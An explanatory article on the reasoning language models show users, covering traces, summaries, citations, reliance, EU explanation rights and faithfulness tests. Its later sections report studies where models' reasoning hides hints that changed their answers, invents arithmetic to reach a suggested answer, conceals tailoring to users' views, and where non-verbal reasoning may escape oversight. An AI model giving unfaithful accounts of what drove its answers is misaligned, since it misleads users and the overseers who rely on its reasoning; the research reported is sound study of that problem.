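# Explaining language-model answers to the people who use them

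## What a language model shows a user as its reasons

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. Google also uses one to write AI Overviews, the short answers it places above its ordinary results for some searches. OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Google counted more than two billion users of AI Overviews in 2025, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) say in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of them may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading.

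People ask language models about their health, their money and the law, often as lay users, who lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Nearly everyone, experts included, is a lay user on most subjects. Along with the answer, a lay user often gets an explanation of why it is right, such as a few sentences of justification, a panel of step-by-step reasoning or a row of links. Researchers have begun to test whether these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results are hard to follow without knowing what is on the screen and where it came from.

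### How an answer comes about

Software first splits the user's question into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a token as a small unit such as a word or a piece of a word. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers combines these lists with other numbers fixed during training, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred rounds.

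The numbers between the user's question and the model's answer have no labels. A large model has billions of them, and any one may contribute to many unrelated answers. Researchers can pick out some patterns with effort, but nobody can read a reason such as "it advised against the second tablet because of the stomach" directly from the numbers. So the reasons a user sees are more text, which the model, or a second model, generated in the same way as the answer.

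The reasoning text a model shows can still help it reach its answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one round. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result, which it then uses as input for later rounds. Hashim also cautions that these notes are not a complete record of what happens inside the model, and in tests, models' notes have left out things that influenced the answer.

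How much of its reasoning a model writes in its notes depends on its design. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in part of its Astra model, so that some of the reasoning never takes the form of natural language. The technique passes the numbers through some of the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique's use to keep the reasoning legible. According to Hashim, Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The machine-learning writer Raschka considers the effect ordinary, because more calculation before each token may mean fewer written notes, and making a model bigger would do the same. Either way, the notes can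 get shorter without the answer getting worse, and a reader cannot tell from them how much is missing.

### Four kinds of displayed reasons

Suppose someone with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen and aspirin together. The usual advice is no, because both belong to the same family of anti-inflammatory painkillers and taking them together raises the risk of stomach bleeding. Along with that answer, the user might see any of the following (the wording is invented).

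| What the user sees | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Ibuprofen is an NSAID. Aspirin too. Wait, do they mean low-dose aspirin for the heart? They said headache. So two NSAIDs, bleeding risk, advise against." | The model generates it before the final answer, working towards it |
| Reasoning summary | "Checking whether two common painkillers interact and weighing the risk to the stomach." | A model, often a different one, shortens and rewrites the trace |
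| Post-hoc explanation | "The two drugs act in a similar way, so taking both adds to the risk of stomach bleeding." | A model generates it after the answer, to justify it |
| Links to sources | A link to a health service's page on ibuprofen | A search system retrieved the page |

The three kinds of prose look much alike on the screen, but they differ in when they were written and what they could have influenced. A trace comes before the answer and can change it. In the example, the model might have gone on to ask which aspirin the user meant. A post-hoc explanation can't change the answer, because "no" is already in the text when the explanation starts, and every later token continues from there. If the answer had been "yes", the same procedure could have produced reasons for "yes". This applies both to a justification below an answer and to a reply to a follow-up "why?".

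### What the products display in late 2026

Users of the leading chatbots mostly do not see reasoning traces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appear to be summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 for their experiment because DeepSeek makes the model's traces available.

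According to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company hides the trace because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules for answers and because competitors could profit from it. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models also get only a summary, and only if they request it, according to the company's guide *Reasoning models*. OpenAI has also released models called gpt-oss, whose raw traces developers can read. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show those traces to users, because they may include harmful content or the developer's private instructions. In ChatGPT, a summarizer model reviews the trace and blocks harmful content, so the summary leaves material out for safety as well as for length.

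Anthropic's practice is similar and, for developers, a little stricter. The thinking text its models return is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the trace itself, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the summary field stays empty unless the developer asks for it, so an app that runs on Claude may show its users no reasoning at all. Asking for the reasoning in the chat may not work either, since several of these models may refuse to reproduce it in the answer. According to *Using extended thinking*, Anthropic's help page for the feature, users of the Claude 4 generation in Claude's own app saw a timer and a "Thinking" section they could click to open. The page also says that the text sometimes breaks off with a notice when safety systems have flagged what comes next. Anthropic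 used to show more of the reasoning. With the first Claude 4 models, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising and users saw the rest in full, according to the company's report on those models, as quoted in a forum thread, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*.

ChatGPT has made it harder to separate the reasoning that comes before an answer from the explanation that comes after. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since October 2026 GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, and add findings as it goes. It therefore writes the opening sentences of such an answer before it has done some of the reasoning that a user would naturally assume led to them. The amount of reasoning also depends on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists levels for paying users from Instant to Pro, which runs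 on Astra, the model in the dispute over unwritten reasoning. At the Pro level, several agents can work on parts of a task in parallel, and the user can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

ChatGPT places citations in answers that draw on a web search, and often a "Sources" button below them. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu, and predicted that very few users would make the extra click. Google's AI Overviews include links within the text. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in the spring of 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Inexperienced searchers may be more likely to type whole questions, and therefore to get an AI Overview.

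### From a question to an AI search answer

An AI search answer is one that a model writes from retrieved web pages. The process has five steps, and a mistake can occur at any of them.

1. *The query.* The system may not search for the user's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and it may draw on what it has stored about the user from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Rewriting can change the question. Someone who takes a small daily aspirin for the heart has a different problem from someone with a headache, and the query "ibuprofen aspirin interaction" loses the difference.

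2. *Retrieval.* A search engine returns pages. ChatGPT may look at the first batch and then send narrower queries; in the CCR8 example it goes on to search for one particular compound. The pages may be out of date, or about another drug, or just bad. Google describes the sources of AI Overviews as "top web results", yet Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The cited domains were on the whole more credible than those on the first page, so this is no sign of poor sources. It does mean that the ranking a user can see is not the one that picked them.

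3. *Selection of passages.* Web pages are long, and a system may pass only parts of them to the model. An excerpt can keep the rule and lose the exception two paragraphs further down.

4. *Writing.* The model generates the answer token by token from the question and the passages together. Google argues that tying the model to retrieved pages makes invention less likely, which is reasonable, but the tie is not a lock. A model can fill a gap with something from its training, merge two pages that concern different doses, or turn a "may" into a "does".

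5. *Attaching links.* The system sets a link beside a sentence. The page behind it may contradict the sentence, or may not mention the matter at all. Xu and colleagues found both in AI Overviews.

OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is good advice for catching mistakes in the last two steps, but it helps less with the first three. For example, an answer to a heart patient might cite a page about headache tablets, which is the wrong page even if it supports every word of the answer.

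### Faithful, plausible, verifiable

The field of explainable AI predates chatbots and developed around narrow systems, such as those that look for tumours in X-rays or score loan applications. An explanation might be a heat map, which coloured the parts of the image that had counted most, or a list of weighted features, such as income and years at the same address. A separate procedure usually computed these from the system's inputs and outputs or its internal numbers. Palod and colleagues describe the old problem as winning people's trust in a reliable system that could not communicate in their language. Language models reverse this problem, because they write fluently but their reliability is in doubt. A heat map can mislead too, but hardly anyone mistakes it for an argument. A written explanation reads like a colleague's account of how they worked something out, and readers are apt to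 trust it as much.

The reasons a model displays can be judged on three separate properties. Faithfulness is how closely the reasons match what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing they are to a reader, whether or not they are faithful or correct. Verifiability is how well a given reader can check the answer from what is displayed, with the effort that reader is willing to make.

Suppose that a model answers "yes" to the person with the headache, and gives as its reason that pharmacies sell both drugs without a prescription, so they must be safe together. Suppose also that the model really does reach its answers this way: testers find that it approves every pair of non-prescription drugs and objects to any pair that includes a prescription drug. The explanation is then entirely faithful, but the method is bad and the answer is wrong. A pharmacist would see the flaw immediately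 because the explanation describes the method faithfully. A lay user may well find the reason sensible. They can check that the pharmacy sells both drugs off the shelf, but that doesn't show that the drugs are safe together.

In the opposite case, a model answers "no" with a clear paragraph on stomach bleeding and a link to a health service's page, although it only reproduced a familiar warning from its training text without working anything out. The paragraph is an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer, but it is correct and plausible, and a reader can verify the answer in a minute. This is plainly the better display for the person holding the two packets. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will answer the next thousand questions.

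Whether a reader can check a summary of a model's reasoning depends on the reader and the subject as much as on the text. Anthropic's developer page has a sample in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary consists of three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 is 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the result is 21. Anyone who knows the method and can multiply can check each line. OpenAI's guide has a sample about the capital of France. Its summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the one-sentence answer contains no such hint. A reader who did not already know the capital would find nothing in the summary to check.

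### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust a system. People rely on a system when they accept its answer or act on it. Trust and reliance can differ. Someone may say in a survey that chatbots shouldn't be trusted, then take both tablets that evening because a chatbot said it was fine. Palod and colleagues therefore had participants judge whether each answer was correct and separately rate their trust.

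Overreliance is accepting wrong answers. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones (Palod and colleagues use "appropriate trust" for much the same thing). Both parts of that definition are needed. If a model is right nine times out of ten, a user who accepts every answer will also be right nine times out of ten, without reading any explanations. A display that only made hesitant users accept more answers would therefore raise their scores and seem successful. The test is whether users reject the wrong answers, which is why Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment wrong.

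## Arguments for giving users a breakdown, and the conditions they depend on

The usual argument for showing lay users a breakdown of an answer is that it will help them reject wrong answers. It has five premises:

1. Users act on answers that they cannot judge directly.
2. A breakdown replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones.
3. The displayed steps bear on whether the answer is right.
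4. Users will check the steps.
5. Users are able to check them.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. A breakdown doesn't help a user who could check the steps but doesn't, or one who reads every line but lacks the knowledge to judge it.

### Splitting a hard judgement into steps

Hardly anyone disputes that people act on answers they can't judge. The person with the headache has to decide whether to take both tablets. But people may not need to judge an answer if they can judge its source, which is how most people treat a pharmacist. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of someone who is right 60% of the time on some task and is helped by an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. That person should accept the system's recommendation, with or without reasons. How far this objection applies depends on how accurate the model is on the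 question at hand, and on whether the user knows how accurate it is.

A breakdown doesn't always make the judgement easier, either. The painkiller answer might split into four steps: ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory, aspirin is too, anti-inflammatories can make the stomach bleed, and taking two of them adds to the risk. The user can confirm the first two in the packet leaflets. The last is nearly the original question, so most of the difficulty remains in that step. The user must also judge whether the steps together support the conclusion, and whether one is missing, such as a step about taking daily aspirin for the heart.

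Mistakes in checking also add up. Suppose a reader wrongly doubts one correct step in twenty, and these mistakes are independent. In a breakdown of ten correct steps, the reader will wrongly doubt at least one about 40% of the time. Designers of decomposition methods try to choose steps that a reader can judge, and a later section covers the results.

A user may judge every step correctly and still not know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld describe two ways this happens. First, an AI system can make a bad decision for a credible reason. In their example, it classes a film review as positive and highlights the phrases about stunning special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looked only at the highlights would agree with the system. Second, a system can reach a correct answer for the wrong reason, and a careful reader may then reject the answer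 or, at best, work the problem out from scratch and save no time.

### When sound-looking reasons are evidence

Reasons inform a user only if they look sound to that user more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its reasons look sound for 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 720 of those have sound-looking reasons. Of the 200 wrong answers, 90 do. An answer with sound-looking reasons is therefore right in 720 cases out of 810, or 89%. Now suppose the reasons look sound for 90% of the wrong answers as well. Then 720 of the 900 answers with sound-looking reasons are right. That is 80%, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so reading the reasons doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is right.

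This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers whose reasons look sound ÷ share of wrong answers whose reasons look sound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the first case it is 90/45, or 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1. In the second case it is 1, so the odds do not change. The same calculation works for answers whose reasons look doubtful.

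| Model's accuracy | Reasons look sound when right / wrong | Sound-looking answers that are right | Doubtful-looking answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% / 45% | 89% | 42% |
| 80% | 90% / 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% / 45% | 97% | 78% |

In the first row, a user who accepts the sound-looking answers and rejects the rest makes the right call 830 times in 1,000, compared with 800 for a user who accepts everything. That is a small gain for a lot of reading. In the last row, the same policy reduces the number of right calls from 950 to about 883, because even the doubtful-looking answers are mostly right. With reasons of this quality, the policy helps only when the model is right less than about 85% of the time. Above that, a user who must accept or reject each answer, and who considers wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer equally bad, does better to ignore the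 reasons. The reasons can still help users decide which answers deserve a second opinion, especially where a wrong answer is dangerous.

The two percentages depend on the reader as well as the text. The same paragraph about stomach bleeding might score 90% and 10% with a pharmacist and 90% and 90% with a customer. Better writing can also lower the likelihood ratio. If a more fluent model raised the figures from 90% and 45% to 99% and 90%, its reasons would convince people more often in both cases, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.1.

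### Whether checking is worth the effort

Informative reasons don't help users who skip them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) use an idea from behavioural economics to explain when people do this. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from it. Those who engage either do the task alone or verify the AI's answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. The others accept the answer. If going through the explanation takes as much effort as the task, adding one doesn't make engaging easier, and there is no reason to expect less overreliance.

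Checking an answer may save little time. As a rough example, suppose a wrong answer wastes an hour of the user's time and a check catches half of all errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, checking saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or six minutes per answer on average. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking saves a minute and a half, and following even one link may take longer than that. Users who skip the check may be lazy, or they may have judged correctly that it isn't worth the time. Checking is worth much more when a wrong answer could cause stomach bleeding, but users can only take this into account if they know bleeding is possible.

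Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested the account on mazes, in experiments that Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes. They asked online workers to find the correct exit from mazes of three difficulty levels. An AI system proposed an exit, sometimes the wrong one, with no explanation or with one of several kinds:

- turn-by-turn directions in words
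- the proposed route drawn in red
- a red route that stopped where it hit a wall
- a route that changed from red to blue at the wall

The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. No explanation made a difference on easy mazes. Overreliance fell when the drawing showed that the route crossed a wall, and it fell most on the hardest mazes and with the colour change. In a separate experiment, workers relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for a correct solution.

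These results support the cost-benefit account well, but checking a path through a maze takes only effort, while checking the answers to most real questions also takes knowledge. Everyone can see that a line through a wall is a mistake. A bonus might persuade a lay user to spend twenty minutes on a paragraph about drug interactions, but it wouldn't give them the knowledge to tell which sentence is false.

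### What makes an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They aim for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Accepting every answer or ignoring every answer would only match the performance of one of them, so the person has to tell the good answers from the bad and spend effort only on the bad ones.

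A route drawn through a maze lets a person quickly check the answer, and Fok and Weld compare it to what computer scientists call a certificate. For example, it may take a very long search to find out whether three colours are enough for a map on which no two neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a coloured map border by border. An explanation helps in the same way when the system has done the slow search and the person only has to do a quick check.

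The check may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. The check may also help less when the question asks for a comparison, such as which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to the recommended exit would hardly help, because the user would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two, but that showing all three paths would help. Lay users often ask for comparisons, such as which painkiller is safest or which mortgage is cheapest, and a clear case for one option leaves them to do most of the comparing themselves.

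Two explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare their film review with a question about where Albert Einstein was born. In both cases, the system highlights a passage of text. A sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm settles the question, but praise for the special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. Explanations clearly produced complementary performance in five of them, and by their own classification these were also the only five in which the explanation allowed verification. The match is striking, but they classified the results after the outcomes were public, and a borderline case could easily have gone the other way.

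Fok and Weld accept that verifying an answer takes some knowledge of the task. Even someone solving a maze has to know what counts as a valid path. They draw on older research about how groups of people agree on an answer, where one condition for agreement is that members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution. Some lay users may meet this condition, since recognising a solution often takes less knowledge than finding it. Someone who could never have planned the search for a tax rule, for example, may understand the rule when they read it. But some answers can't be verified even with an explanation. A reader can't confirm today that a given prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the reader nor the system can observe.

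### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how someone who remains a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which only people in the field can assess, from exoteric ones, which an outsider can assess at once or later. "Ibuprofen reduces the protective lining of the stomach" is esoteric to most people, while "The leaflet warns against taking this with aspirin" is exoteric. Goldman expects much of an expert's argument to be esoteric, and adds that novices are also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. This is a serious difficulty for the premise that lay users can check a breakdown, because the steps that matter most to the conclusion tend to be the ones they can't assess.

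Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use instead of settling the matter alone. Language-model users have some version of each, but most are weaker than they would be with human experts.

Goldman puts the experts' arguments first on his list, and he thinks they can help even a novice who can't follow them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. He calls this indirect justification, because the novice relies on the expert's performance rather than the truth of what they say. A user who asks one chatbot one question sees no such debate. They could stage one by asking a second model to attack the answer, but Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too, and language models reply smoothly whether they are right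 or wrong.

Agreement from other experts is also easy to imitate. A user can put the same question to four chatbots in a few minutes, and four matching answers feel like a consensus. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many followers there are. Chatbots can share mistakes without copying one another, because developers train their language models on much of the same text, and two AI search answers may rest on the same web page. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would have made different mistakes.

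Goldman's next kind of evidence is the judgement of people who can assess the experts, including formal credentials. The nearest equivalents for a model are published test scores and independent evaluations. There are many of these, but a high score on a medical exam doesn't show that a model will answer a vague question from someone with a headache well. Users can also consider interests and biases, which may be easier to spot in a linked page than in the model. A vitamin shop, for example, has an obvious reason to recommend vitamins. Goldman's last kind of evidence, the expert's track record, suits language models better than the other four.

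### Judging the record instead of the reasons

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing an issue for oneself from assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. It calls the first extremely unpromising for novices, since they lack experts' training. A lay user who works through a breakdown step by step is trying to assess the issue for themselves. On this view, companies would help such users more by showing them how often the model is right on questions like theirs.

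Fok and Weld provide a definition that fits this view. In their "strategy-graded" definition, relying on the AI's answer is appropriate when you can expect it to do better than you would, for example because of its past performance. They reject the common idea that reliance is appropriate when the accepted answer turns out to be right, because nobody can know that in advance. By their reasoning, a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and was unlucky made no mistake.

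A record of a model's accuracy is most useful when it distinguishes between kinds of question. Suppose the model with 80% accuracy is right 95% of the time on two-thirds of its questions, such as those about common medicines, and 50% of the time on the rest, such as those about local benefit rules. A user who saw the right figure beside each answer would know to trust the painkiller answer and to ring the benefits office about the benefits answer, without having to judge any step. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers override in snow because they know it goes wrong there.

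Relying on a model's past record also has weaknesses. A record cannot pick out the wrong answer among many of the same kind, and Fok and Weld point out that deferring on past performance alone can't produce complementary performance. Somebody has to collect the record on questions like those lay users ask, in the words they use, and the record goes out of date when the company replaces the model. A user's own experience is limited and skewed towards questions where mistakes become obvious. For example, someone who has got fifty good recipes from a chatbot has learned little about how well it answers questions about drug interactions.

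Users can also combine records and reasons. In the odds calculation, the record gives the odds before reading, and the reasons give the likelihood ratio. If the deciding steps require specialist knowledge, that ratio will be close to 1 for a lay user, so a good record is more useful than an explanation of any length. But a user who can quickly check a decisive step, for example by reading a warning printed on the packet, may have grounds to override the record.

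### A right to an explanation

Another argument for explanations is that when an organisation uses an automated system to decide something about a person, that person may be entitled to know why, so that they can challenge the decision. Several European Union laws contain a version of this right, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. This argument applies even if explanations don't make anyone a better judge of answers.

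The GDPR, the older of the two, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, recounts the facts in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). A woman had asked for a small amount of credit for a phone contract, and an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that held her data refused to explain the rating, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. BEUC reads the ruling as requiring an explanation detailed enough for the person to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

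The GDPR's safeguards cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a doctor usually makes the formal decision, even when an AI system has flagged the scan. The human oversight that should protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Ankolekar also doubts that patients could use the explanations they received, because between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and applying health information.

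Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one respect, because it can apply even when a human made the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Medical devices generally count as high-risk under a different annex, so Ankolekar's patient may fall outside the article. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

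The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so people probably can't make much use of it before then. Even after that date, the Act will generally not apply to older systems until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

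These explanations need to be faithful because the person will use the reasons to challenge the decision. If a lender cites an applicant's income when an out-of-date address caused the refusal, the applicant will contest the wrong thing. A lay user who asks a chatbot about two tablets has no right to such an explanation under either law, because nobody has made a decision about them and they choose for themselves whether to take the tablets.

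## Tests on models: does the displayed reasoning match what produced the answer?

A person who contests a refused loan needs the lender's real reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two tablets are safe mainly needs a right answer, but the real reasons also matter if something irrelevant influenced that answer. For example, a model might say the tablets are safe because the user's question implied that they were, then display a pharmacological explanation that doesn't mention the question's influence. To test for this, researchers plant an influence and check whether the displayed reasoning mentions it, or damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. With more effort, they can trace part of the calculation and compare it with the model's own account.

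### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the answer would mention it. The score is the share of these changed answers for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

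Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right option always came in the same position, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong option.

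Companies have since trained models to generate long reasoning traces before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign of completeness. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and produced a derivation in several steps that reached 4 using some invented arithmetic.

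Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) made a wider comparison, using the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. The table shows its lowest and highest results alongside the earlier ones, including Chua and Evans's (2025) comparison of R1 with DeepSeek's V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning.

| Model | Who tested it | Hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint |
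|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

The two rates for R1 differ by 20 points, which suggests that a rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Differences in scoring account for some of the spread. Young scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

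A second paper on the same experiment, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), shows that the results depend heavily on what counts as mentioning the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a keyword search found a word such as "professor" or "expert" in the trace or the answer in 97.6% of cases. But a language model that judged the full reasoning classed only 53.9% as acknowledging the hint's influence. Presumably many traces note the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer as though the opinion had played no part.

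The keyword search also compared the trace with the visible answer, and this result is the most relevant to users, who mostly don't see traces. In 55.4% of 10,506 hint-driven cases, the trace contained a keyword and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, 93% of traces mentioned the hint and none of the 819 answers did. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear for other reasons, but the imbalance is too large for these flaws to explain. A reasoning summary can also omit the hint.

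AI search raises a further problem because much of the influence on an answer comes from retrieved text. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with text showing, for example, that the user was liberal or conservative. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives search results and documents. They checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the text came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

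The cues in that experiment were signs of a user's preferences, such as emails and browsing history. The result therefore suggests caution about personalised search answers, but it doesn't show that traces hide the influence of ordinary web pages. Users also put hints in their own questions, such as "It's fine to take both drugs, isn't it?" A user who wants an unprompted opinion would do better to ask whether the drugs interact.

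### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

A model generates its trace before its answer, but the answer may not depend on the trace. To test whether it does, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) damaged the reasoning of an early Anthropic assistant model and asked the model to answer again.

In one question, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to say what share of the whole population owns at least four. The model correctly reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Because the model could reach the correct answer without the change, the written reasoning did affect its answer to this question.

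In a second version of the test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences have not changed it. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its score on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%.

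Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends most on its reasoning when it can't answer correctly without it. But on logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised the score by only a point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that a model depended more on its reasoning when it answered subquestions separately.

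*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a newer version of the test, which corrupts steps at different positions in the chain. According to Young's summary, steps influence the answer less once the chain is 70% to 85% complete. The end of a long trace, where a hurried reader might look for the decisive argument, may therefore affect the answer least.

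When researchers alter a model's reasoning, the result is harder to interpret if the answer stays the same than if it changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have memorized the answer, or it may have several ways to reach it and use another when one fails. The deleted step was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it the first time.

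Even when the answer does depend on the trace, the user may not learn how. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' traces that told them to leave an obvious item out of an answer. One example was to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientists had adopted him. The inserted sentences affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

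### Tracing the computation inside

In the third kind of test, researchers look for the calculation itself. Anthropic researchers developed a method called circuit tracing, in which they pick out patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts and follow how one pattern affects the next. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a shorter one.

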